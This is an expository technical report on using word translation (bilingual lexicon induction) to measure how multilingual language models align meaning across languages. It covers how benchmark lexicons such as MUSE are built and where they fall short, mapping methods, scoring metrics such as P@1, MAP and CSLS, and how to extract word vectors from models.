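# Word translation as a test of whether language models share meaning across languages

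## What word translation is supposed to reveal

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages. The text usually includes far more English than any other language, yet the model can often use a skill or fact it learned in English when it works in Spanish or Estonian. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. One explanation is that the model represents words and sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. The degree to which it does so is called its cross-lingual alignment, and word translation is an easy and popular way to measure it. A researcher takes a list of word pairs that count as translations of each other (a bilingual lexicon), gives the model one word from each pair, reads out its best match in the other language, and counts how often that match agrees with the list. This task is called bilingual lexicon induction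 (BLI).

The reasoning behind the test is mostly intuition, and *IsoVec* (2022), a paper on word vectors, describes it that way. If a shared space of word vectors yields a good translation dictionary, the space is presumably good and useful for other tasks. Dhar and Bisazza (2020), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Syntactic Transfer in Multilingual Recurrent Neural Networks*, interpret the score as a measure of how well two languages' word vectors align. They also draw a parallel with psycholinguistics, where researchers have long asked how much a bilingual speaker's two languages share in the mind. They distinguish vocabulary from grammar, which a test on single words does not measure.

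English "dog" and Spanish "perro" look nothing alike, so a model cannot match them by comparing letters. It may map both words to one internal representation, or it may keep a separate one for each language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ask which of these a model does with "cat" and French "chat". Making this question precise requires a few facts about what is inside a model.

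### Tokens, vectors and layers

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. A common word may be one token and a rare one three or four. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a table that holds a fixed list of numbers, or vector, for each one (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *Do Llamas Work in English?*). This vector is called the token's embedding, and in the smallest Llama 2 model it has 4,096 numbers.

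The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and all earlier positions, and adds it to the vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, which Wendler and colleagues call a "latent". After the last layer, the model uses one more table of numbers to convert the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it chooses the next token from those probabilities.

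A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state depends on the surrounding text. Older systems gave each word one vector. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) point out that in newer models the vector changes with context and belongs to a token, which may be only a fragment of a word. These models therefore have no single vector for "perro", and a tester has to construct one. The tester must decide whether to feed in the word alone or average over several sentences that contain it, how to combine its pieces, and which layer or layers to use. As a result, two people can run the word translation test on the same model using quite different vectors.

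To compare two vectors u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A single value is hard to interpret by itself because the average similarity within a model can be quite high, as Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) warn in the survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*. In such a model, even two unrelated words may score 0.8.

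### Four claims about "dog" and "perro"

"The model represents the two words alike" can mean at least four different things:

- (a) The English and the Spanish word vectors have a similar layout. "Dog" stands to "cat" and "house" roughly as "perro" stands to "gato" and "casa".
- (b) "Dog" and "perro" lie close together in one space, without any fitting.
- (c) The model produces "perro" when someone asks for the Spanish for "dog".
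- (d) The model uses one common internal code for both words, and works with that code whichever language the text is in.

Each of these claims can be true where another is false, but it is easy to infer one from another, and people are tempted to do so when a model scores well on one version of the test.

The idea of a similar layout comes from Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. They trained word vectors for English and Spanish separately. This training moves words that occur in similar contexts, such as "school" and "university", closer together. Since speakers of all common languages talk about the same world, in which a cat is smaller than a dog, the words for animals or for the numbers one to five should have a similar layout in each language. In a strict version of the claim, linking every word to its nearest neighbours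 produces English and Spanish networks that match link for link. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, treat this as an assumption that needs testing. Even without an experiment, there is reason to doubt it, because English has a single "the" where German has "der", "die" and "das", so one point in the English network corresponds to three in the German one.

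Even a perfect match in layout does not put translations close together. Suppose word vectors had only two dimensions, so that a direction is an angle on a circle, and suppose the Spanish words have exactly the English layout, turned by half a circle:

| English word | Angle | Spanish translation | Angle | Nearest Spanish word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | perro | 180° | casa, 60° away |
| cat | 30° | gato | 210° | casa, 90° away |
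| house | 120° | casa | 300° | perro, 60° away |

Claim (a) holds perfectly here, but (b) fails because, without fitting, the nearest neighbour is wrong for all three words. Rotating the Spanish circle by 180 degrees makes all three correct. This rotation is a simple example of a mapping, a linear transformation fitted to carry one language's vectors onto another's.

This kind of mismatch is normal when spaces are trained separately, because nothing in training fixes a space's orientation. In *Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction without Lexical Data*, Denisová and Rychlý (2025) trained word vectors twice on the same Czech text, from different random starting values. They disguised the words in the second copy by putting an "x" before every letter, so that "apple" would become "xaxpxpxlxe". Each word's correct translation is therefore its disguised form. Both sets of vectors reflect the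 same patterns of use, but a mapping is still needed to align them.

Closeness, claim (b), itself comes in a weak and a strong form. Hämmerl and colleagues define weak alignment as the condition that "dog" is more similar to "perro" than to any other Spanish word. Strong alignment requires in addition that "dog" is more similar to "perro" than to any other English word. The weak condition can hold while the two languages lie far apart, as *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) points out. A second toy example shows how. Give every word three numbers, two for its meaning and one for its language:

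- dog = (1, 0, 2) and cat = (0, 1, 2)
- perro = (1, 0, −2) and gato = (0, 1, −2)

The cosine similarity of "dog" and "perro" is −0.6, and that of "dog" and "gato" is −0.8. "Perro" is therefore the closest Spanish word to "dog", and a test that searches only Spanish words counts the translation as correct. But "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8, so the closest word to "dog" by far is an English word with a different meaning.

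The same four vectors illustrate the common code of claim (d). Without the third number, "dog" and "perro" are identical. Dumas and colleagues consider a structure of this sort, in which a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part at right angles to each other, so that either can change without affecting the other. Hämmerl and colleagues make a related conjecture, that a classifier trained on a task in one language may succeed in another by relying on the part of the vector that matters for the task, even if the whole vectors look dissimilar. Under either view, low similarity between whole vectors is weak evidence against a common code. High similarity does not establish that the model uses one, because the later layers might not use the component that "dog" and "perro" share. Testing whether they do requires intervening in the model, for instance by activation patching,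 which copies a hidden state from one run into another to see how the output changes.

Producing the translation on request, claim (c), does not by itself show shared meaning, since a printed dictionary also gives "perro" for "dog". Dumas and colleagues describe how a language model might translate without shared meaning, as one of two rival hypotheses. Under this hypothesis, the representation of a concept is always entangled with its language, and the model translates by a step specific to the language pair, such as from English-dog to Spanish-dog. Such a model would translate correctly without a common code. But it would need a separate step for each of the 90 ordered pairs that ten languages make, whereas a common code would need only 20 steps, one into the code and one out of it for each language. This is a reason to expect a common code in a model with limited capacity, but it doesn't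 prove that one exists.

A model can also fail at word translation even when it shares meaning across languages. A multilingual encoder, which turns text into vectors but does not write text, may place "dog" and "perro" side by side and still be unable to answer. One workaround is to give it a sentence with a blank where the translation belongs. But the encoder fills a blank with only one token, as Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023) point out in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, so it cannot produce a translation of two or more tokens. A model that does write text can also have a shared representation but be unable to reliably produce the Spanish word from it. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements: the languages a representation comes from must connect to the shared space, and so must the output language. When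 a translation is wrong, the score alone is not enough to identify which connection is missing.

(d) can be true even if a model represents some things differently in each language, as it must to determine whether to write "dog" or "perro". The question in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) allows for this difference: it is whether models have shared representations with language-specific decoding. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives a detailed example. It splits the task of naming the opposite of "small" into an operation (find the opposite), its input (small) and the language of the answer. If a model has a common code in this sense, the first two are the same in English, French and Chinese and only the last differs. The code also need not be neutral between languages. Wendler and colleagues distinguish a model that first translates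 into English from one that works in an abstract "concept space" that is merely closer to English than to other languages.

Körner and colleagues use "concept" to mean a mental representation that different words express across languages, and they write it in capitals, as in MILL. One concept can have several words even within a language. For SHOP, Dumas and colleagues accept French "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". Scoring with a lexicon that lists only one of them will count the others as errors.

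### Words that look alike

"Dog" and "perro" make a clean example because their spellings differ, but many translation pairs are spelled alike. Cognates here are words with similar form and the same meaning in two languages, such as English "culture" and Spanish "cultura". Historical linguists reserve the term for words with a common ancestor, like English "night" and German "Nacht", and exclude loanwords, such as "balustrade", which English took from French. Because the model gets only the text and not the etymology, this report counts loanwords as cognates unless a study separates them.

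A false friend has the same or a similar form in two languages but different meanings. French "coin" means a corner, and French "course" can mean a race. Lexical overlap is broader and covers any words or tokens written identically in two languages, whether or not their meanings match. It includes short tokens like "an", which Wendler and colleagues mention as common in English, French and German.

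A script is a writing system, such as the Latin alphabet, Cyrillic or Chinese characters. A difference in script can hide a cognate. For example, Russian "культура" sounds much like "culture" and means the same, but the two words have no characters in common when stored on a computer.

When two languages spell a word the same way, a model can represent the two words similarly, or translate one into the other, without connecting their meanings. If "coin" is a single token, English and French text use the same embedding for it, so the two words have a similarity of exactly 1 before the first layer, even though "coin" means a piece of money in English and a corner in French. A model can also translate "balustrade" correctly between the two languages by copying it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) makes the more general point that some of the overlap between languages inside a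 model may come from surface features rather than shared meaning.

### From word vectors to language models

Mikolov and colleagues wanted to fill gaps in the dictionaries that translation software used at the time, not to test for shared meaning. In *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2017) trace the idea back to the 1990s, when researchers linked vectors of simple word counts through a small starter dictionary. After 2013, word translation became the usual test for methods that map one language's vectors onto another's, scored against ready-made lexicons such as MUSE. In that form it is evidence about layout, claim (a). Multilingual encoders then put many languages into one network, so researchers could check directly whether translations had similar vectors, without fitting a mapping first. *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological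 Signals* (2020) describes feeding single words into multilingual BERT, an encoder from Google that covers about 100 languages, and ranking the candidate translations. In the same year, Vulić and colleagues returned to the 2013 approach with newer vectors, fitting a mapping between those from separate BERT models for each language. Large language models that write text can simply be asked for the word. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with prompts of the form "The English word dog in Spanish is", which tested claim (c). Dumas and colleagues used the same kind of prompt in an experiment on claim (d), swapping hidden states during the translation task.

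## The bilingual dictionaries behind the test

Every version of the word translation test uses a bilingual lexicon as its answer key, so a wrong or missing entry changes the score even if the model stays the same. The usual score, precision at 1 (P@1), is the share of source words whose top-ranked candidate is a listed translation. Researchers generate most of these lexicons automatically, and their method affects which words are included and which answers count as correct.

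### How researchers make the lists

The most widely used collection is MUSE. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) made its dictionaries with an "internal translation tool" for *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They were unhappy with lists from online tools such as Google Translate, which ignored words with several meanings, and with lists from the phrase tables of translation systems, which were noisy or came from small amounts of text. A MUSE dictionary has up to 100,000 word pairs, and a word can have several translations. The test list for each language pair has 1,500 source words, and the collection now covers 110 language pairs, counting each direction separately.

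Nobody cleaned the output by hand. *Aligning Word Vectors on Low-Resource Languages with Wiktionary* (Izbicki, 2022) prints the last ten entries of the Thai test list, which include "bdfutbol", "efm" and "getparent", each listed as its own translation. "Getparent" is a scrap of JavaScript from a web page, so matching it correctly is no evidence that a program can translate Thai.

In *How to (Properly) Evaluate Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings*, Glavaš, Litschko and colleagues (2019) wanted scores that are comparable between language pairs. They translated frequent English words with Google Translate and built lists for all 28 pairs of eight languages, such as Finnish and Turkish. Because the lists cover the same words, a low score for one pair can't be due to harder vocabulary. But Denisová and Rychlý point out that the lists give only one translation per word, so a correct synonym lowers the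 score.

Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, started from Open Multilingual WordNet, a family of databases that group words into sets of synonyms. They paired every word in a set with every word in the matching set in the other language. Then they added the other forms of each word using inflection tables, mostly from the UniMorph database, so that Polish "morzami" is paired with Czech "moři" (both the instrumental plural of "sea"). Their 40 dictionaries cover five Slavic and five Romance languages and leave out English. BabelNet, a larger network that combines WordNet with Wikipedia and other sources, also groups words by concept.

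Pairing whole sets of synonyms makes a hit easier but lets in some doubtful translations. Laville, Morin and Langlais (2022), in *About Evaluating Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, counted 21 Italian translations of French "abandonner" (to abandon), among them "abortire" (to abort) and "sfollare" (to evacuate). They also object to testing all 46 forms of a verb like "injecter" (to inject) and recommend keeping only the dictionary forms. Many of the 46 are hardly ever used, which makes a hit harder.

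Izbicki took translations into English from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that volunteers edit. The paper calls these translations "human annotated", but the annotators are Wiktionary's editors, not people recruited for the test. Izbicki set quotas of 500 nouns, 350 adjectives, 300 verbs and only 50 proper nouns for a full test list. Only eight languages have enough entries to fill one. Izbicki counts 298 languages as testable because they fill at least 80% of a shorter list of 250 words. Wiktionary mostly lists dictionary forms, so a correct answer in another form often counts as wrong.

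### Proper nouns

Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, had people label every pair by part of speech in ten MUSE test lists, which covered translation to and from English for German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. The labelling took over 40 hours. On average, the lists into English consisted of 49.6% common nouns, 24.9% proper nouns, 12.5% verbs and 12.9% adjectives and adverbs. The annotators counted pairs of identical words as proper nouns unless they were real cognates or loanwords, on the assumption that such words could be part of a brand.

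A proper noun refers to a person, place or company but has no dictionary meaning for two languages to share. Its vector depends heavily on what happens to be in the training texts. The English-German list had 384 pairs of names and the English-Danish list had 330, with 279 names in both. RCSLS, a program that fits a mapping from a training dictionary, found the correct translation for 89.21% of these shared names in German and 51.30% in Danish, although it did about equally well on other words in the two languages.

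Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suspected that the cause was Wikipedia, the source of the word vectors. It had 5.8 million articles in English, 2.3 million in German and 0.2 million in Danish, so the German and English editions probably shared more subjects than the Danish and English editions did. To test this, they repeated the German-English experiment with vectors from text collections that overlapped less in content. P@1 fell from 83.0% to 37.6% for names, but only from 69.0% to 64.0% for common nouns and from 57.9% to 55.5% for verbs. A score on names therefore largely measures how similar the two bodies of text are.

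They then removed the names, along with a few invalid pairs, and scored five programs again. The lists shrank by about a quarter. The P@1 scores from English for RCSLS and for VecMap, another program that fits a mapping from a training dictionary, were as follows:

| English into | VecMap, all words | RCSLS, all words | VecMap, names removed | RCSLS, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74.7% | 79.0% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
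| Danish | 64.6% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Bulgarian | 48.8% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| Hindi | 41.1% | 38.3% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Arabic | 43.5% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 45.8% |

VecMap scores higher than RCSLS on the full Danish and Arabic lists, but lower once names are removed. Names raised both programs' scores for German and lowered them for Bulgarian, Hindi and Arabic, so no standard correction can be applied to old results.

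The choice of list can also change which word vectors look better. In *Evaluation of the Cross-lingual Embedding Models from the Lexicographic Perspective*, Denisová and Rychlý compared the English-Korean MUSE list with one they drew from a hand-corrected dictionary, leaving out names. They measured recall, the share of listed translations that appear among a program's ten best candidates. On MUSE, VecMap's recall was 49.00% with Wikipedia vectors and 35.44% with vectors from general web pages. On the other list, it was 29.41% with Wikipedia vectors and 36.24% with web vectors. Names may not fully explain the difference, because MUSE also had more international words such as "algebra" and fewer verbs, which are harder to match.

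### Correct answers that the lists omit

Removing the names left 1,125 English words in the English-Bulgarian list. RCSLS was right and VecMap wrong on 125 of them, and the reverse was true for 50. RCSLS therefore led by 75 words, or 6.67 percentage points in P@1. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues then checked by hand whether the answers marked wrong really were wrong.

VecMap's 125 apparent errors broke down like this:

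- 54% were valid translations in a form that the list omits. For "joke", the list has "шега", and VecMap chose "шегата", which means "the joke".
- 19% were valid synonyms or other senses. For "bench", the list has "пейка" but not "скамейка".
- 27% were real errors, such as "гара" (train station) for "depot".

Of RCSLS's 50 apparent errors, half were real, such as "къщичка" (cottage) for "pond". If only real errors count, the gap becomes:

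(0.27 × 125 − 0.50 × 50) / 1,125 = 8.75 / 1,125 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The paper prints the same formula but gives the result as 0.1, which seems to be an arithmetic error. With either figure, nearly all of RCSLS's lead disappears.

RCSLS chooses the dictionary form more often, but that seems a weak reason to give it credit. The list accepts "пейката" (the bench) and rejects "шегата" (the joke), so the omissions look accidental. A program that answers "the joke" for "joke" has also found the right meaning, which is what matters if the test is about shared meaning.

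Missing translations can only lower a score, but they lower it more for some programs and languages than for others. They are also hard to fill in. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tried to add missing forms automatically from UniMorph, but this added only 240 Bulgarian forms and hardly changed the gap. Another option is to convert the program's answers to dictionary forms before scoring them. For Estonian "tund" (hour), a program may return Slovak "hodiny", "hodinu" and "hodín", which are all forms of the correct answer, "hodina". In Denisová and Rychlý's experiments with Estonian-Slovak and Czech-Slovak, this conversion raised recall by up to about 7 points.

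Words with several senses can raise or lower the score. English "customs" can mean traditions (French "coutumes") or border checks ("douanes"). If the list has both, a model gets full P@1 credit for either, so every extra translation makes the task easier. In the English-French MUSE list, 802 words have at least two translations. Laville and colleagues found that for 69% of these words, the listed translation that VecMap ranked highest was also the most frequent one in French. A model could therefore score well while connecting only the most common senses. VecMap scored 78.8% on this list by P@1 but 72.8% by mean average precision, which takes into account the rank of every listed translation.

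If a dictionary lists only one sense of a word, a correct translation of another sense counts as an error. Conneau and colleagues blame this for their low English-Esperanto score of 28.2%, since the online lexicon they used for that pair did not cover multiple senses. The listed word was among the top five candidates 46.5% of the time, which fits their explanation. Esperanto also has much less text to learn from than French or German, which probably contributed to the low score.

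### Common words and related forms

MUSE takes its test words from frequency ranks 5,000 to 6,500, according to Izbicki. These words are fairly common, which raises the score because common words are easier to translate. Czarnowska and colleagues measured a P@1 of 83% from Catalan to Portuguese for the 10,000 most frequent words, and 40% for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

Many rare words are unusual forms of common ones, so grammar may explain part of the drop. For French plural commands, P@1 into Spanish was only 1.5%. To test the choice of form separately, Czarnowska and colleagues gave the program only the forms of the correct Spanish word to choose from. It picked the right form 78.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% on the ordinary task. Wrong forms therefore probably explain less than half of the ordinary errors, and in the rest the program chose the wrong word.

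Rarity alone does not make a word hard to match. In the experiment with disguised Czech words, Denisová and Rychlý divided the vocabulary into five frequency groups, the rarest including words that occur only six times. With most vector sizes, P@1 differed by less than one point between groups. But both sets of vectors came from the same text, so each rare word had the same few contexts in both. In two real languages those contexts differ, and a few examples may not show that two words mean the same thing. Rare words may therefore score low because there is too little text, so a high score on common words cannot be assumed to hold for the rest of the vocabulary.

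Researchers usually fit a mapping to a training dictionary and score it on a separate test list, but forms of the same word can appear in both. Czarnowska and colleagues found that, in 12 MUSE dictionaries, about 299 of the 1,500 test words (20%) were forms of a word in the training dictionary. In the French-Spanish dictionary, for example, "perdre" (to lose) is a training word and "perdent" (they lose) is a test word. Because the program has already trained on one form of the verb, it only has to find the right form of the translation. They call this semantic leakage and warn that it can inflate results. In their own dictionaries, they kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

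Laville and colleagues disagree that this is a fault. A human translator who knows Spanish "hablar" (to speak) can work out a rare future form of it, and they see no reason to penalise a program for doing the same. This is a good defence if the purpose is to extend a dictionary, but weaker if the score is meant to show that two languages' word vectors have a similar layout, because that claim concerns words whose position the program was not given. The problem does not arise when a tester compares vectors inside one model without fitting a mapping, because that requires no training dictionary.

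### English on one side

*How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (2025) notes that 90 of the 110 MUSE pairs include English. Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019), in *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, argue that this makes the test too easy. English has far more text than other languages, and its words have few forms, with no grammatical gender and hardly any case endings. They tested ten languages in all combinations, and the average P@1 was 37.3% with the best setting for each pair. The average was 44.2% from English, the highest of any source language, and 53.1% into English. However, English was not always the easiest partner. Portuguese to Spanish reached 88.1%, so similarity between the two languages also matters.

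To test more language pairs that don't include English, Anastasopoulos and Neubig created 4,704 new dictionaries by joining existing ones through English. For example, Portuguese "trabalho" translates to "job" and "work", which translate to seven Czech words. This method also introduces errors, because English merges forms that other languages keep apart. Four forms of the Greek adjective "ειρηνικός" all become "peaceful", which then becomes "pacifico", "pacifici" or "pacifica" in Italian. Without a correction, the dictionary would accept an Italian plural for a Greek singular, which would raise the score. Where they could, they used grammatical labels to filter out such mismatches, which removed about 60% of the entries in the 2,964 filtered dictionaries.

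The dominance of English also limits what a good average can show. A model might connect both Estonian and Slovak to English but do much worse at connecting them to each other. A test with English on one side of every pair would not detect this.

### The lists in recent studies

MUSE is still the standard benchmark. Denisová and Rychlý (2025) cite papers from 2018 through 2025 that use it, and they treat its missing translations, names, frequency skew and leakage as current problems. *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* also lists XLing (the lists by Glavaš and colleagues) and PanLex-BLI, which covers 15 languages with little text. Both avoid MUSE's concentration on English, but Denisová and Rychlý think they share many of its other faults because they were also compiled automatically.

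Tests for language models that write text draw on other sources. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a word translation benchmark for such models, combines two lexicons, GATITOS and the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, and uses PanLex for words that neither covers. The benchmark leaves out languages with fewer than 100 entries, but a list near that limit still gives only a rough estimate. With 100 test words, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

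Wiktionary is also still used, though not only for testing. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* to replace words in English training text with their translations. They had 48,195 entries for German and 4,197 for Swahili. In a sample lamb recipe, "stock" in the sense of broth becomes "Vorrat", a store of supplies, and "cinnamon" becomes "Zimtbaum", the cinnamon tree. Sedova and colleagues accept such errors because they only want the two languages to occur together in the text. If the same entries were used as an answer key and "Vorrat" were the only translation of "stock", a model that answered "Brühe" (broth) would be marked wrong.

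Denisová and Rychlý's disguised Czech words avoid all of these faults because the correct answer for every word is known in advance. With vectors of 100 or 300 numbers, most of the programs they tested scored 100%. The test cannot show whether two real languages share meaning, since both sides are Czech, but it shows that these programs can recover a matching layout almost perfectly when one exists. Their much lower scores between real languages must therefore come mainly from differences between the languages, the training texts or the answer keys.

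## Scoring by nearest neighbour

A lexicon supplies the right answers, but a tester still needs a way to get answers out of the model. One way is to compare word vectors and treat the most similar word in the other language as the model's translation. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this also works for encoders and for plain word vectors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Get a vector for each source word in the lexicon and for each word in a large target vocabulary.
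2. If necessary, fit a mapping that carries the source vectors into the target language's space.
3. Rank all the target words by their similarity to the source word.
4. Check the top of the ranking against the lexicon.

Conneau and colleagues used 1,500 source words and 200,000 target words. Dhar and Bisazza kept those sizes for networks they had trained on several languages at once, but compared the networks' embeddings directly, without step 2. A shorter list of candidates makes the task easier. With 200,000 candidates and one listed translation, a random guess has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right, so even a P@1 of 5% is far above chance.

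The similarity in step 3 is usually the cosine. If the mapping is a matrix W, the answer for source word s is the target word t with the highest cos(Wx, y), where x and y are the vectors of s and t.

### Fitting the mapping

To fit W, Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 word pairs from a dictionary. Let the columns of a matrix X be the source vectors of these pairs and the columns of Y the vectors of their translations. The best mapping is the one that minimises the total squared distance between the mapped words and their translations:

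W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖²

With vectors of 300 numbers, W has 90,000 entries. Many programs allow only orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it, so the distances and angles between the English words stay as they were. Finding the best orthogonal W is known as the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

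This decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation or reflection. The solution leaves out the stretch. For the toy words on a circle, whose Spanish layout was the English one turned by 180 degrees, the solution is exactly that half turn.

The restriction matters because an orthogonal mapping can align two languages only if their layouts already match. An unrestricted mapping can usually fit every training pair perfectly if the vectors have more numbers than there are training pairs, even if the words are paired at random. Hidden states in the smallest Llama 2 model have 4,096 numbers, so this could happen with 3,000 pairs. A good fit on the training pairs is therefore no evidence that the layouts match, and the mapping must be tested on different words.

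Even an orthogonal mapping can fit common words and miss differences elsewhere. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small language models, some on English only and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted orthogonal mappings between pairs of models on 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white. In all 32 comparisons, the positions differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between two English-only models with different random starting values. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers. Every comparison was between English and English, so differences between languages are probably at least as easy to miss.

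### From a ranking to a score

Precision at k (P@k) extends P@1 to the k highest-ranked candidates:

P@k = (source words with a listed translation among the top k) / (all source words)

P@1 ignores most of the ranking. If the only listed translation comes second, it gets no credit, just as if it had come thousandth. If a word has several listed translations, only the highest-ranked one counts.

Mean average precision (MAP) takes every listed translation into account. Suppose a word has m listed translations, and they appear at ranks p₁ < p₂ < … < pₘ. Its average precision is:

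AP = (1/m) × (1/p₁ + 2/p₂ + … + m/pₘ)

MAP is the mean of AP over all source words. Laville and colleagues compare a system that ranks a word's two translations first and second with one that ranks them first and thousandth. P@1 is 1 for both systems, but AP is (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1 for the first system and (1/1 + 2/1,000)/2 = 0.501 for the second. When a word has only one listed translation, AP is 1 divided by that translation's rank, and the mean of these values is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

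Laville and colleagues recommend MAP over P@k, as Glavaš and colleagues did earlier. For English-Russian, VecMap had a P@1 of 44.9%, but a correct translation was among the top five for 72.0% of the words. MAP, which also counts correct translations ranked below first place, was 51.3%. On the Spanish-French lists by Czarnowska and colleagues, which give an average of 3.37 translations per word, MAP was lower than P@1 (45.0% against 57.6%).

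MAP is the better measure if the lexicon is good, because it shows whether a model connects more than one sense of a word. But if the lexicon pairs "abandonner" with 21 Italian verbs, a low MAP may mean only that the model left out the doubtful translations.

### Words that are near everything

Some vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, whatever the words mean. A hub can be the top candidate for dozens of unrelated source words, and it is the wrong translation for nearly all of them. Other words are not the nearest neighbour of any source word, so a plain search never returns them.

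Hubs arise because points tend to be almost equally far apart when they have many dimensions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. With 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre of the data is then slightly closer to all the others, which is enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many of them.

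Hubs also occur in large language models, but they are not harmful in every operation. When a model chooses the next token, it compares a hidden state with every entry in its output table. Nielsen and colleagues found many hubs in this comparison, but they were frequent tokens such as "the" and were often good guesses. In one test, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top guess was a hub and 28% when it was not. But harmful hubs generally appear when a researcher compares a model's vectors with each other using an ordinary distance measure, and Nielsen and colleagues advise correcting for them.

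The usual correction in word translation is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Conneau and colleagues introduced:

CSLS(s, t) = 2cos(s, t) − r(s) − r(t)

Here s stands for the source word's vector after any mapping. r(s) is the average cosine between s and its ten nearest target words, and r(t) is the average cosine between t and its ten nearest source words. A hub is close to many source words, so its r(t) is high and it loses more. Take an invented source word with r(s) = 0.55:

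| Candidate | Cosine with s | r(t) | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 − 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Hub | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.24 − 0.55 − 0.65 = 0.04 |

CSLS ranks the right word above the hub, reversing the order given by cosine. The term r(s) is the same for both candidates and can't change their order, so *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding by Multilingual Neural Language Models* (2018) leaves it out. The term does affect the order in a search from a target word back to the source words.

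With the same vectors and Procrustes mapping, CSLS raised Conneau and colleagues' P@1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English-Spanish, from 68.4% to 73.5% for English-German and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English-Esperanto. Averaging over 5 or 50 neighbours instead of 10 made almost no difference.

CSLS uses no translations, so it doesn't leak any answers, but it does change what the test measures. It shows whether two words are closer than is normal for each of them, which is reasonable to measure. A tester who wants to know whether translations lie closest together should still count the word in the invented example as a failure, because the hub is the closest vector. Scores with and without CSLS are therefore not comparable.

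### Taking a word vector from a language model

A language model has no single vector for a word, so step 1 involves several choices. Vulić and colleagues measured how much they matter in BERT, an encoder with 12 layers. They took word vectors from separate BERT models for English, German, Russian, Finnish and Turkish, fitted mappings with VecMap on 5,000 word pairs and tested another 2,000. These are some of their English-German scores:

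| How they obtained the word vector | MRR |
|---|---|
| Top layer, word alone | 0.104 |
| Top layer, average over 100 sentences | 0.287 |
| Layer 3, average over 100 sentences | 0.400 |
| Average of all layers, word alone | 0.446 |
| Average of all layers, word alone, with BERT's start and end markers | 0.313 |
| Average of all layers and 100 sentences | 0.542 |

Every row uses the same models and lexicon, yet the highest score is five times the lowest. Layer 3 was the best single layer for this pair. Lower layers generally did better than upper ones, perhaps because the upper layers adapt a word's vector more to its sentence. Including the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input lowered the score in every configuration.

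Putting words in sentences helped multilingual BERT more than it helped the separate models. Multilingual BERT's MRR over ten language pairs, with all layers averaged, rose from 0.217 for the word alone to 0.277 with ten sentences per word. The separate models' MRR rose only from 0.396 to 0.402. The difference may arise because it is often unclear which of multilingual BERT's 104 languages a word by itself belongs to.

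Another choice is whether to remove what all words of a language have in common. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, tested this on multilingual BERT's embeddings with English words and their translations into 11 languages. They averaged the embeddings of random tokens from each language, on the assumption that differences in meaning cancel out and only the language's own component remains. Then they moved each word from one language to the other:

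new vector = word vector − source language average + target language average

In the toy example with three numbers per word, "dog" is (1, 0, 2), the English average is (0.5, 0.5, 2) and the Spanish average is (0.5, 0.5, −2). The new vector is (1, 0, −2), which is exactly the vector for "perro".

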